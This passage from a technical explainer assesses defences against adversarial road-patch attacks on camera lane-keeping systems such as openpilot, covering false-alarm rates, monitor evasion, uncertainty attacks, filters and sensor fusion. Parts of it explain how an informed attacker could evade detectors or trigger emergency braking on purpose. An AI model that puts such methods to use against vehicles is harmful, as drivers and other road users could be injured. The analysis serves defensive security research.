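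But successive frames are nearly identical. Suppose that a wrongly flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 72 flagged frames then come in runs that average ten frames, which makes 7.2 runs an hour. The number of runs that last at least k frames is

7.2 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ an hour

| Flagged frames required | Wait after the first | False alarms if frames are independent | False alarms if they come in runs |
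|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 72 an hour | 7.2 an hour |
| 2 | 0.05 s | 1 in 14 hours | 6.5 an hour |
| 3 | 0.10 s | 1 in 14,000 hours | 5.8 an hour |
| 5 | 0.20 s | Practically none | 4.7 an hour |
| 10 | 0.45 s | Practically none | 2.8 an hour |
| 20 | 0.95 s | Practically none | 1.0 an hour |

The 90% is illustrative, but any disturbance that lasts longer than the wait will pass the test. For example, rain that disrupts the monitor for ten minutes would pass every test in the table.

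### How long the car can afford to wait

In a dirty road patch attack, the car reaches the lane line about 0.9 seconds after it starts to veer. The monitor has less time than that to respond, because the car keeps drifting while the steering wheel turns back.

A rough calculation gives the limit. Suppose the attack turns the wheel at its maximum rate for a time t, after which the software turns it back equally fast. If j is the rate at which sideways acceleration builds up, the car's largest deviation is about 1.94 × j × t³. Without a correction, the car would reach the line, at a distance D, after a time T, where D = j × T³ / 6. Setting the largest deviation equal to D gives

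t ≈ 0.44 × T

For T = 0.9 seconds, the correction has to start within 0.40 seconds. Waiting for eight flagged frames takes 0.35 seconds, which would just leave enough time, but waiting for ten takes 0.45 seconds, and the car would cross the line. On a narrow local road, where T can be as short as 0.7 seconds, the correction has to start within 0.31 seconds.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the monitor flags the first frame in which the car veers and that the software can still determine which way to steer. An earlier warning would help a lot. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, confidence fell about half a second before the car reached the patch, just long enough to wait ten frames. None of these waits leaves an average driver the 2.5 seconds needed to react.

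### Why nearly all alarms would be false

The share of alarms caused by an attack also depends on how common attacks are. If a car meets a attacks an hour, the monitor detects a share d of them and it raises f false alarms an hour, that share is

a × d / (a × d + f)

Suppose a car meets one attack in 100,000 hours, which is about 270 years of driving an hour a day. Even if the monitor detects every attack, 2.8 false alarms an hour add up to 280,000 false alarms for each real one. The false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 hours for half of the alarms to be real.

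The same effect appeared in tests of a collision monitor. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small network to predict whether a planned trajectory would lead to a collision. They tested it on simulated emergencies, where 50% of the samples were dangerous, and on recorded drives, where 8% were. With the threshold set to detect half of the dangerous samples, 95% of the alarms were correct in the emergencies but only 63% in the recorded drives. The monitor ranked samples by danger about equally well in both tests. If only one sample in 10,000 were dangerous and the monitor flagged safe samples as often as in the recorded drives, about one alarm in 500 would be correct.

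Xiong and colleagues also counted each run of flagged frames as one event, which is closer to what a driver would experience. With one false alarm every two minutes, their best monitor detected 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the driving program. This rose to 71% to 84% with one false alarm every 30 seconds.

Fifty minutes of test driving is too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour. As a rule of thumb, it takes three hours without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one an hour, and it would take 300,000 hours to show that it is below one in 100,000 hours.

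Better rules can reduce false alarms considerably and still leave too many. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports a drop from 1.54 to 0.34 false alarms a minute for a monitor that detects conflicts with other road users, but that is still about 20 an hour. The figures are uncertain because they are based on only nine false alarms before the change and two after it, in less than six minutes of driving. The improvement came from letting the monitor abstain. Hysteresis, which keeps an alarm on until the score falls below a second, lower threshold, mainly made the alarm steadier.

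### Does the cause matter?

One response to these figures is that a monitor does not need to identify attacks. If tyre marks are about to lead the car into a wall, the car should slow down just as it would for an adversarial patch. Xiong and colleagues apply this principle by judging monitors on whether they detect wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar images.

This makes the base rate less of a problem, because ordinary errors are probably much more common than attacks. Let c be the cost of a needless response, m the cost of a missed error that the response would have prevented, and q the share of alarms that are correct. Responding is worthwhile if

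q × m > (1 − q) × c, or q > c / (c + m)

If a missed error is 10,000 times as bad as briefly easing off the accelerator, easing off is justified when at least one alarm in about 10,000 is correct. In the example above, attacks alone would not justify it, because only one alarm in 280,000 would be correct. But if ordinary shadows and repairs mislead the car once in 100 hours, about one alarm in 280 is correct, and slowing down gently is clearly worthwhile.

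The argument against frequent caution is that c is often much larger, as with hard braking on a highway or a sudden handover to a driver who isn't ready. If a needless response does a hundredth as much harm as a missed error, about one alarm in 100 has to be correct, and the same monitor no longer meets that threshold. The argument that the cause doesn't matter therefore works only for mild responses.

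The best response also depends partly on the cause. Driving slowly for ten minutes makes sense in heavy rain. If the cause is a patch, the car must switch within a fraction of a second to a path that does not rely on the altered lane lines. Timing helps a monitor somewhat in telling the two apart, because rain usually changes the whole image for minutes while a patch comes into view quickly. However, the shadow of a bridge also comes into view quickly.

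### How drivers respond to frequent alerts

Frequent false alarms can also make drivers less likely to respond to real ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything, so most alarms are false. People may then respond more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry wolf effect.

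The evidence from driving is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to follow warnings, and others in which they made little difference. One study found an advantage to unreliable warnings, because drivers who ignored them were less affected when the system missed a hazard. In the paper's own experiment with false alarms, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings.

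Drivers seem to switch off lane alerts that annoy them. ITS International reports that IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, checked 184 Hondas that had both forward collision warning and lane departure warning. Forward collision warning was on in all but one of the cars, but lane departure warning was on in only a third. Shifted lanes at roadworks were one source of needless alerts. In IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, the lead author, Ian Reagan, says that lane alerts can go off fairly often without imminent danger, and that beeps seem to annoy people more than vibrations do.

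Better design appears to have helped keep lane systems switched on. According to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles brought in for service had them on, compared with 51% in a similar study eight years earlier. In the University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*, however, nearly 45% of drivers reported having turned lane-keeping assist off. The two figures are compatible because a driver may turn a system off and later turn it back on.

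These figures concern alerts for ordinary drifting, not suspected attacks, but designers face a similar conflict. An engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers, says in CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems study shows* that earlier intervention makes a car easier to insure but more annoying to drive.

A driver who switches off lane keeping because of false alarms is no longer exposed to a dirty road patch attack, but also loses the system's everyday safety benefit. Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars* cites European Commission figures suggesting that lane-keeping systems could reduce injuries from crashes in which a car leaves its lane by 20% to 30%.

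## What happens when the attacker knows about the monitor?

An attacker who knows about a monitor can look for a pattern that misleads the network without raising the alarm. In a 2017 study, informed attacks defeated all ten detectors tested. Those attacks could change small digital images freely, whereas a road patch has to work in print and from many angles, so it is uncertain how well such attacks would work against lane keeping. An informed attacker can also trigger the alarm on purpose, which is dangerous if the car responds by braking hard.

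### A warning sign that the attack had no reason to hide

The defence by Jiao and colleagues switches on when openpilot's confidence in the lane lines falls. The road patches they tested were not designed to keep that confidence high, so the fall was a side effect that other attacks may not produce.

Jiao and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, but the attack they tested uses that knowledge only against the original openpilot. They expect their method to work against other attacks "that cause perception uncertainties", but an attacker who knew about the monitor would look for attacks that don't cause them.

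If confidence stays above the threshold, the defence does nothing. If it falls in only some frames, the memory of recent frames could even help the attacker, because the defence selects the recent frame with the highest confidence. An informed attacker may have made the wrong lines look the most certain.

Grewal and colleagues' tests of uncertainty monitors and the tests by Sahu and colleagues of their detector, AD², did not include informed attackers either.

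### One search with two goals

Without a monitor, the attacker looks for the change δ that bends the path most. Suppose that a monitor computes an uncertainty u and raises an alarm when u exceeds a threshold h. The informed attacker's task is then to

maximise ℓ( f(x + δ), f(x) ) over all δ in P with u(x + δ) ≤ h

Having to evade the monitor can only reduce the attacker's options, so the best attack that evades it is never stronger than the best attack overall. The monitor's protection depends on how much weaker the evading attack is.

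For small changes to the image, geometry gives a rough idea of how much steering error the attacker gives up by avoiding the monitor. A change to a camera image is a step in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, about 393,000 in all. One direction in that space increases the steering error fastest, and another increases the uncertainty fastest. The attacker can step at a right angle to the second direction, which leaves the uncertainty roughly unchanged, and still increase the steering error. If the two directions are 60° apart, this step can have sin 60°, or 87%, of the effect on steering that a step of the same length in the first direction would have. The monitor greatly weakens the attack only if the two directions almost coincide.

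### Ten detectors and ten defeats

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, 2017) proposed using dropout uncertainty to detect attacks, on the idea that altered images lie outside the region ordinary images occupy and that the network should be less certain there. The detector combined this uncertainty with a density estimate, which measures how closely an image's features inside the network resemble those of training images. It reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

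Two months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested both parts of this detector and eight other methods. Their version of the dropout detector ran the network 30 times and added up the variances of its outputs. It caught 96% of digits altered with two older attacks, one of them FGSM, with less than 1% false alarms. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, it caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

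Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks against the detector itself. The detector still caught 60% of the images from their first attempt, a failure they traced to a poorly chosen formula for the search. Their second attempt looked for images that many random versions of the network would all misclassify in the same way, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The detector would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped after the first attempt, so a failed informed attack is weak evidence for a monitor unless the researchers tried hard to make the attack work.

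The table shows how four of the detectors performed. The last two columns compare the size of the change that an informed attacker needed with the size needed to attack an unprotected network.

| Detector | Caught when attacker was unaware, digits | Change needed, digits | Change needed, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "attack" class in the network | 98.5% | 1.10 times | Under 1.05 times |
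| Separate detection network | 98% | 1.13 times | Under 1.05 times |
| Density estimate | No figure given | 1.86 times | Did not work |
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% | 1.80 times | About 5 times |

The two detectors that looked best against unaware attackers gave almost no protection against informed ones. Carlini and Wagner found that the least effective of the ten methods were those using a second neural network, which is a bad sign for AD² because it is such a network. The density estimate resembles SVDD in that both measure distance between learned features. On photographs, the density estimate gave the altered image a more normal score than the original 80% of the time.

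Dropout uncertainty was the only method that Carlini and Wagner considered "not completely broken", although even a change five times as large was invisible to people in the photographs. All ten detectors in the study failed against an attacker who could change every pixel of a small image, but this does not prove that every possible detector must fail.

### Why detecting an attack is almost as hard as resisting it

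Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a more general result. Suppose a detector withstands all changes up to a size ε. It accepts the original image x and labels it correctly, and it either rejects each altered image or labels that correctly too. Anyone with this detector could build a classifier that labels every image and withstands changes up to ε/2:

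1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of the altered image. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly.

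The second step would take far too long for a real network, so this is not a practical way to build a classifier, but it is a useful check on published claims. The construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim of very robust detection therefore implies a breakthrough in robust classification, and should be treated with suspicion.

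Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

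The proof does not rule out good detectors, and it leaves open the possibility that unlimited computing time would make classifiers more robust. It also doesn't cover road patches, because it requires a measure of size in which two changes of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Patches are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, which doesn't meet this requirement. An image with a patch on the left and an image with a patch on the right each differ from the original by one patch, but they differ from each other by two.

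Labels are less of an obstacle for lane keeping, because the same steps work for lane positions if "correct" means, for example, within 10 cm of the true line.

### Making a network look certain

An attacker may want to change only the uncertainty. If snow already makes the network misjudge the lane, for example, it is enough to suppress the warning. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, define two attacks of this kind, whether or not the network's answer is correct:

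overconfidence attack: minimise U(x + δ)
underconfidence attack: maximise U(x + δ)

U is the uncertainty estimate, and the size of δ may not exceed ε. The first attack causes a system to accept unreliable outputs, while the second causes it to reject so many good outputs that it becomes unusable.

The 2023 experiments covered only overconfidence attacks. Ledda and colleagues trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and altered each pixel by at most about 3% of the brightness range. At that limit, the variance between the five members of an ensemble fell to about 0.000001. In networks trained with dropout, the variance between passes fell to about 0.0001. Classification accuracy did not drop.

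The researchers also mixed 600 familiar photographs with 900 unfamiliar ones from another collection, CIFAR-100. Without an attack, the uncertainty estimates separated the two groups reasonably well. But when they altered the unfamiliar photographs strongly enough, the monitors rejected the familiar ones first.

Monte Carlo dropout was the most robust method and ensembles were the least. But in Grewal and colleagues' driving tests, which had no attacker, ensembles gave the best warnings. A manufacturer that chose its monitor using bad-weather tests could therefore pick the one whose warnings are easiest to suppress. Ledda and colleagues suggest that using more than five networks in an ensemble might help, though this would require more computation.

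Making the network both wrong and certain is harder than making it only wrong. In a classifier, uncertainty rises as the attack switches the answer from the right class to a wrong one, and falls only as the attack gets stronger. A monitor is therefore most likely to detect weak attacks that stop near the switch. Lane positions have no sharp boundary like the one between classes, so the pattern may differ in lane keeping.

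A test on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which the network labels every pixel, gave a similar result. Making the network label the whole picture as background removed uncertainty throughout the image. Forcing a wrong label on the picture changed a large region but reduced uncertainty less. The paper illustrates this with only two pictures.

### Stopping a car on purpose

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (2026), measured attacks in both directions. They call the gap between the highest and lowest uncertainty that an attacker can produce for an image its uncertainty span:

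span = U(x + δ↑) − U(x + δ↓)

δ↑ is the change that raises uncertainty most, and δ↓ is the one that lowers it most. In an ordinary network that labels every pixel, the average span between the two resulting uncertainties was 2.64 out of a possible 3.04. The attacker could reduce the uncertainty to zero, or raise it above 2.5 for almost every image.

If an attacker can push an image's uncertainty score both above and below the alarm threshold, the attacker can choose whether the alarm sounds. Raising the threshold makes the alarm easier to avoid, and lowering it makes the alarm easier to trigger.

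In the defence by Jiao and colleagues, an alarm triggers emergency braking. They did not test whether an attacker could set it off deliberately, but this is probably possible, since even a patch designed only to steer the car lowered the confidence scores. Triggering the brake would be easier than steering the car, because the pattern would not have to push the car to a particular side or keep working as the car left its lane and the camera's viewing angle changed.

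The main danger is being hit from behind. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) and brakes at 3.5 m/s², openpilot's limit according to Chen and colleagues. The driver behind takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes twice as hard. That driver needs a gap of about 22 m to avoid a collision, but a car following one second behind is only 20 m away.

Even without a collision, repeated braking for no visible reason could lead the driver to switch the defence off, leaving the car open to the original attack. Gentler braking would give the attacker less to gain, but it would do little against a patch that takes the car out of its lane in a second. A designer therefore cannot fully protect against both attacks by adjusting how hard the car brakes.

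Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to an alarm from AD² by stopping safely or switching to a backup controller that parks it. Anyone able to trigger the alarm could then make the car stop.

### How much does a road patch restrict the attacker?

Defenders can argue that an attacker has far less freedom with a road patch than with a digital image. The pattern has to look like dirt, survive printing and work in changing light, and each restriction rules out some of the ways an attacker could hide uncertainty from the monitor.

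However, the original attack was stronger than it needed to be, since even its faintest patterns, which changed brightness by an average of 0.018, nearly always succeeded. If a patch designed with knowledge of the monitor needed the same increase as the attacks on the dropout detector, its average change would rise to between 0.03 and 0.09. The lower figure is about Sato and colleagues' middle setting, which raised little suspicion, and the higher one is above their strongest. The comparison is rough because the networks and the measures of change differ, but it suggests that either the attacker or the defender could succeed.

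To steer the car, a patch must also work over roughly fifteen frames, and an attacker who knows about the monitor has to avoid triggering the alarm throughout. If the patch evaded the monitor in 98% of frames and the frames were independent, it would evade it in all fifteen 74% of the time. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the true figure would probably be closer to 98%. Monitors that raise the alarm only after several flagged frames are even easier to evade.

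An attacker could try to exploit that wait by disturbing only some frames. Sahu and colleagues blurred one frame in four on a simulated route, which cut the driving score of the Transfuser program from 100 to 18. But the car stayed closer to the lane centre, at an average distance of 0.13 m compared with 0.23 m without the attack, so the lower score came from other driving errors. The need to keep turning the wheel seems to protect lane keeping against such brief disturbances.

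### Would a random monitor be harder to fool?

If the monitor switches off different units each time, an attacker cannot tailor a pattern to one exact network. The attacker has to find a pattern that works on many versions of the network, which is about as hard as attacking a network without access to it. Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction for this reason.

An attacker without access to the target network can often still evade the monitor, though this is harder. In one set of tests on digits, attacks designed on one network with dropout fooled a second one, trained on different data, 90% of the time. Making the change 15% larger raised this to 98%. Sato and colleagues' road patches also often transferred between versions of openpilot, although they did not have to evade a monitor as well.

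The defence by Jiao and colleagues gains little from its randomness because it runs Monte Carlo dropout only after the ordinary confidence scores have fallen. The attacker therefore has to fool only those scores, which involve no random choice. Running dropout on every frame would close this gap, but the calculation already only just keeps up with the camera.

### Can the attacker be precise enough?

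Sahu and colleagues argue that an attacker using sound or electromagnetic interference would need a very precise signal to disturb the camera and also get past AD², and that background noise and other electromagnetic waves would distort that signal. This is plausible when the signal has to reach a moving car, but they did not test it, and they list protection against informed attackers as future work.

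The argument does not apply to their third attack, SNAL, because it changes pixels digitally and so can be as precise as the attacker likes. The argument is also weak for a printed patch, because an attacker can design and test one for weeks beforehand.

### Training the network to resist

Adversarial training shows a network altered images, with correct labels, while it learns. Ledda and colleagues asked whether this usual defence against wrong answers also protects the uncertainty estimate. For a choice between two classes, they derived how it changes the network's confidence. If the true probability of the first class is z, ordinary training leads towards an output of z. Adversarial training leads instead towards

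α = z − β (2z − 1)

where β is the strength of the attack during training. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the output is 0.74, so the network becomes less confident. The researchers argue that this makes it harder for an attacker to bring the uncertainty down to a given level, because it starts higher. Resistance to wrong answers also makes it harder to raise the uncertainty to its maximum, since that maximum lies on the boundary between the classes.

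They then attacked 23 adversarially trained classifiers. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average uncertainty span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on a scale up to 2.30, excluding one network whose lower figure they consider unreliable. For ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 on a scale up to 6.91. In the test that labelled every pixel, the average span was 0.25 for a robust network and 2.64 for the ordinary one. The two networks also had different designs, so training may explain only part of that gap.

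Robust networks could still lose much of their ability to recognise unfamiliar images. Ledda and colleagues tested six of them on photographs from classes that were not in the training data. Attacks lowered the AUROC of five from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. The sixth network's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so it usually assigned less uncertainty to the unfamiliar photographs than to the familiar ones.

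A lane monitor may also lose part of the benefit when engineers set the alarm threshold. A network that is less certain in ordinary traffic needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, so the attacker has less uncertainty to hide. The benefit depends on whether the span shrinks relative to the distance between normal uncertainty and the threshold, which the study did not measure.

The experiments also covered only data uncertainty, because few adversarially trained networks estimate model uncertainty. Each pixel could change by at most about 3% of the brightness range, far less than the largest changes in a dirty road patch. Adversarial training for a lane monitor would have to include changes as large as those in a patch, over whole sequences of frames.

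## How do other protections compare?

Most alternatives either do little against a dirty road patch or need information that the camera cannot supply. Image filters stopped almost no patch attacks unless the filtering was strong enough to impair normal driving. In one test, a small network that checks each detected lane line rejected 98% of the false lines that patches produced, but also about 4% of the real ones. Maps and extra sensors could expose a false lane, but they have their own errors and weaknesses. In simulation, emergency braking and an average driver each prevented fewer than half of the accidents caused by false steering.

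### Filtering the image

A filter alters each camera image before the network processes it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. A manufacturer could add one without retraining the network. Sato and colleagues tried five filters on the dirty road patch. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction leaves fewer levels of brightness. The others add random noise, replace each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood (median blur), or replace the image with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it.

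Each filter was tested at several strengths to measure how often the attack still worked and how often the car stayed in its lane without a patch. Every filter reduced the attack's success at some setting, but at those settings the car also left its lane in normal driving. At settings that did not affect normal driving, 99% to 100% of attacks still succeeded.

The researchers suggest that these filters work mainly against changes too faint for people to see. The size of the change probably matters as well, because a stain near the car covers many pixels, while a distant lane line may be only a few pixels wide. A filter strong enough to remove the stain would erase the line first.

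Filters also did poorly against the strips of sunlight in the Negative Shadow attack. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* filtered images in which a strip had produced a false lane line, then reran the lane detection networks on them. Noise and median blur removed almost none of the false lines, and bit-depth reduction removed at most 18%. JPEG compression at its lowest quality removed 39% to 45% but visibly damaged the image. At qualities more suitable for driving, it typically removed less than 25%.

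Kalman tracking prevented 58.5% to 68% of the false lines. It combines each new detection with the position predicted from earlier frames, so a line that suddenly appears has less influence. Tracking may work less well against a dirty road patch, because the patch bends the detected lines for fifteen frames or more and the prediction would gradually follow. The patch worked against openpilot 0.7.0, which already carried information from frame to frame.

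Local gradient smoothing was developed to counter adversarial patches. It smooths areas of an image where brightness changes unusually sharply between pixels. Sun and colleagues added it to the TCP driving program and repeated JackZebra, their attack from a screen on the vehicle ahead. The attack diverted the car on 9 of 14 routes, down from 13 without the filter. On four of the other five, the car still followed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting off it. On the fifth, the attack had also failed without the filter.

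With so few routes, the drop could be due to chance. The filter may also have been too weak, because the reported blur width is only 0.2, which would barely change any pixel if the unit is pixels. A stronger filter would be risky for lane keeping, because lane lines often have the sharpest edges in a picture of a road, and the stains on a dirty road patch are fainter.

### Covering the patch

Some defences try to find a patch and cover it. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) compared two such programs in tests of vehicle detection in CARLA. Both removed noisy-looking patches but missed a pattern that blended in with its surroundings, so a patch that imitates dirt might well escape them too. One also covered so much of the image that later detection became harder.

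Certified defences give a mathematical guarantee against patches up to a certain size. PatchCleanser blanks out parts of the image with masks, arranged so that at least one hides any such patch. It classifies the image repeatedly, first with one mask and then with two. If every pair of masks leads to the correct answer, no such patch can change the result.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) improved this method by training the classifier on masked images, which raised the share of traffic signs with a guarantee from 1.7–4.8% to 53.5–60.0%. The share had been low because a mask can hide the small symbol that identifies a sign. This problem would be much worse for lane keeping, because a dirty road patch is wider than the lane and a mask large enough to hide it would also hide both lane lines.

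### Training against attacks

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the image. *Securing the Lane* (2025), a study from Graz University of Technology, tested it, along with random noise and blurring, against patches on four lane detection networks in the MetaDrive simulator. Adversarial training and noise significantly reduced the attacks' success without lowering accuracy, while blurring helped less than expected. The result for noise conflicts with the results for dirty road patches and sunlight, so the benefit of noise evidently depends on the network and the attack.

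Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested defences on openpilot's own network, using its estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead, not its lane lines. Their strongest attack, a form of PGD, altered the image of that vehicle in recorded drives. The table shows the average error in metres under this attack, which is positive when the estimated distance is too high and negative when it is too low.

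| Defence | Vehicle within 20 m | Vehicle at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 | +8.5 |
| Median blur | +25.6 | +2.2 |
| Bit-depth reduction | +28.9 | +0.9 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | +5.0 | −21.3 |
| Diffusion cleaning | +5.0 | −3.8 |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | +5.8 | +1.5 |

Diffusion cleaning uses an image-generating network to redraw the picture without the attacker's pattern. It reduced the error at close range about as well as adversarial training did. Random resizing was equally effective at close range but made distant vehicles appear more than 20 m closer. This also happened with images containing ordinary random noise, which had barely affected the unprotected network. A car with this filter might therefore brake for vehicles that are still far away.

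The adversarially trained network also had an average error of −43 m on noisy images of vehicles 60 to 80 m away. This figure may be an outlier or a misprint, because the same network's average errors at that distance were below 2 m under all three deliberate attacks. The researchers interpret the −43 m error as a drawback of training that mainly helps at close range.

Adversarial training also has to cover the type of attack the detector will face. *AdROD* (2026) compared defences using a printed patch on a stop sign. A detector trained on attacks against stop signs did about as well as the study's own defence, while one trained on attacks against images of people did far worse. By the same logic, a lane detector trained on dirty road patches might remain vulnerable to strips of sunlight. In the LanEvil tests, adversarial training made lane detectors slightly less accurate in ordinary shadows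 and reflections.

### Checking each lane line

A second network can check the lane lines that a lane detector outputs. Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, developed a check that works with any lane detector. It fits a curve to each detected line, cuts out a narrow strip of the image along the curve and straightens the strip, so that bends and straight roads look alike. A network with only three layers then classifies the strip as a real or false line. Its training examples of false lines were curves that begin on a real line and then veer away.

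The method seems well suited to detecting a dirty road patch. The patch leaves the real lines visible but shifts the detected ones, so the strip would show stained asphalt where there should be paint. The method is less suited to white stickers and bands of sunlight, which look like lines. Unlike an uncertainty estimate, it can work even when the attacked network's uncertainty is low.

Xu and colleagues tested the check on TuSimple, a dataset of road images. It rejected 96% of the false lines caused by small changes to every pixel, and 90% when the attacker also tried to fool the check. It rejected about 98% of the false lines caused by patches, even with an attacker who knew about the check. These patches could have any brightness but were only about 0.9 m square, less than a hundredth of the area of a typical dirty road patch.

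The check wrongly rejected 4% to 5% of real lines. With two lines per frame and 20 frames per second, 5% would amount to 7,200 wrong rejections an hour. When wrong rejections were limited to 1%, the share of false lines that the check missed rose from 8% to 50% for informed pixel changes, and from 2% to 10% for informed patches that simulated an object on the road.

The informed attack was also weaker than it might have been. The straightening step prevented the researchers from computing a gradient through both networks at once, so they attacked the lane detector first and the check afterwards, and the second attack could partly undo the first. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors based on a second network were the easiest to defeat, so a better attack might succeed here too. Xu and colleagues also leave open how a car should respond when the check rejects a line.

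### Maps, positioning and lidar

Cars at Level 3 and above often use detailed maps that record the curvature and width of each lane, so they depend less on detecting the lines. A pattern on the road cannot alter a stored map. Sato and colleagues suggest comparing the detected lane with such a map, but expect false alarms to be a problem.

Comparing the detected lane with a map works only if the car knows its exact position and direction, because even a small heading error noticeably misplaces the map's lane further down the road. Ordinary mistakes in lane detection would also cause mismatches. Someone also has to survey every road and keep the map up to date. In 2021, Level 2 systems did not generally use such maps, and Tesla had rejected them as impossible to scale.

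Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect lane markings because paint and asphalt reflect the laser differently. In 2021, Sato and colleagues put the price of a unit at $4,000 or more, too much for most private cars. Lidar might also be vulnerable to a dirty road patch, because the patch covers some of the real markings and the copies printed on it may not reflect a laser as road paint does.

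Attackers can also send a car false satellite signals. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes using the camera's lane detection to notice when such signals push a car sideways. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the car's lane position as measured by the camera with its position on a detailed map. After detecting an attack, their software combined several sources to correct the position.

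The same comparison could expose a road patch, but a mismatch between two sources does not show which one is wrong. If the software always discarded the same source, the car would follow the other even when a road patch or false satellite signals had corrupted it. A third independent source would help to identify the wrong one.

### Weighting sensors by their uncertainty

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, and uncertainty estimates can determine how much each one counts. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, did this for a camera and lidar. Their networks estimate an uncertainty V for every small area of each sensor's data and multiply the information from that area by

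exp(−ηV)

where η is a positive number learned in training. A muddy corner of the image then has little influence, while the rest of the image still counts. A second weight shifts the balance between the two sensors as a whole.

To train the estimates, the researchers damaged the data artificially and recorded the severity M of the damage at each point, from 0 to 1. The network learned to match

log V_damaged = log V_clean + αM

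With α = 3, the setting for one group of outputs, V is about 20 times as high where the data are completely destroyed.

The researchers tested the method on 36 routes in CARLA and scored driving from 0 to 100, combining the distance completed with penalties for violations. They compared it with TransFuser, which also uses both sensors but does not estimate their reliability.

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | Weighted by uncertainty |
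|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The scores varied by five to seven points between runs, so the improvement is fairly clear but its exact size is not. The faults included glare, noise, motion blur and mud on the lens, but no adversarial patches. A dirty road patch produces a sharp, undamaged image of a misleading road, so V might stay low. The estimate rose by a factor of only 1.1 for a shift in colour, compared with at least 3.2 for each of the other twelve faults.

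Fusion can also introduce new weaknesses. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) points out that camera and lidar data must match in time, and that an attacker could exploit network delays to misalign them. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds puts the two sensors' views 2 m apart. *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues) reports that most methods for combining cameras with radar have been evaluated only without attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

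### Which protections are fast enough?

At openpilot's 20 frames per second, all processing for each frame has to finish within 50 milliseconds. The times below come from different computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Protection | Time per frame |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing added |
| Lane-line check (Xu and colleagues) | 3 ms added |
| Local gradient smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | About 10 ms added |
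| Simple filters (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | About 20 ms added |
| Sensor weighting (Tao and colleagues) | 34 ms in total |
| Uncertainty-based defence (Jiao and colleagues) | About 50 ms in total |
| Diffusion cleaning with DiffPure (Sun and colleagues) | About 200 ms added |
| Diffusion cleaning with DiffPIR (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | 1–2 s added |

Diffusion cleaning is too slow for lane keeping. DiffPIR takes one to two seconds to repair an image, and in that time a car at 20 m/s travels 20 to 40 m, about the length of a dirty road patch.

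A system can save time by running a slow defence only when something looks wrong. One version of *AdROD* predicts where a stop sign should appear and runs extra networks only if the sign disappears. Until then, processing takes 3% longer than without the defence. The defence by Jiao and colleagues saves time in the same way. In both, an attack that does not set off the trigger also avoids the slow defence.

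### Emergency brakes and the driver

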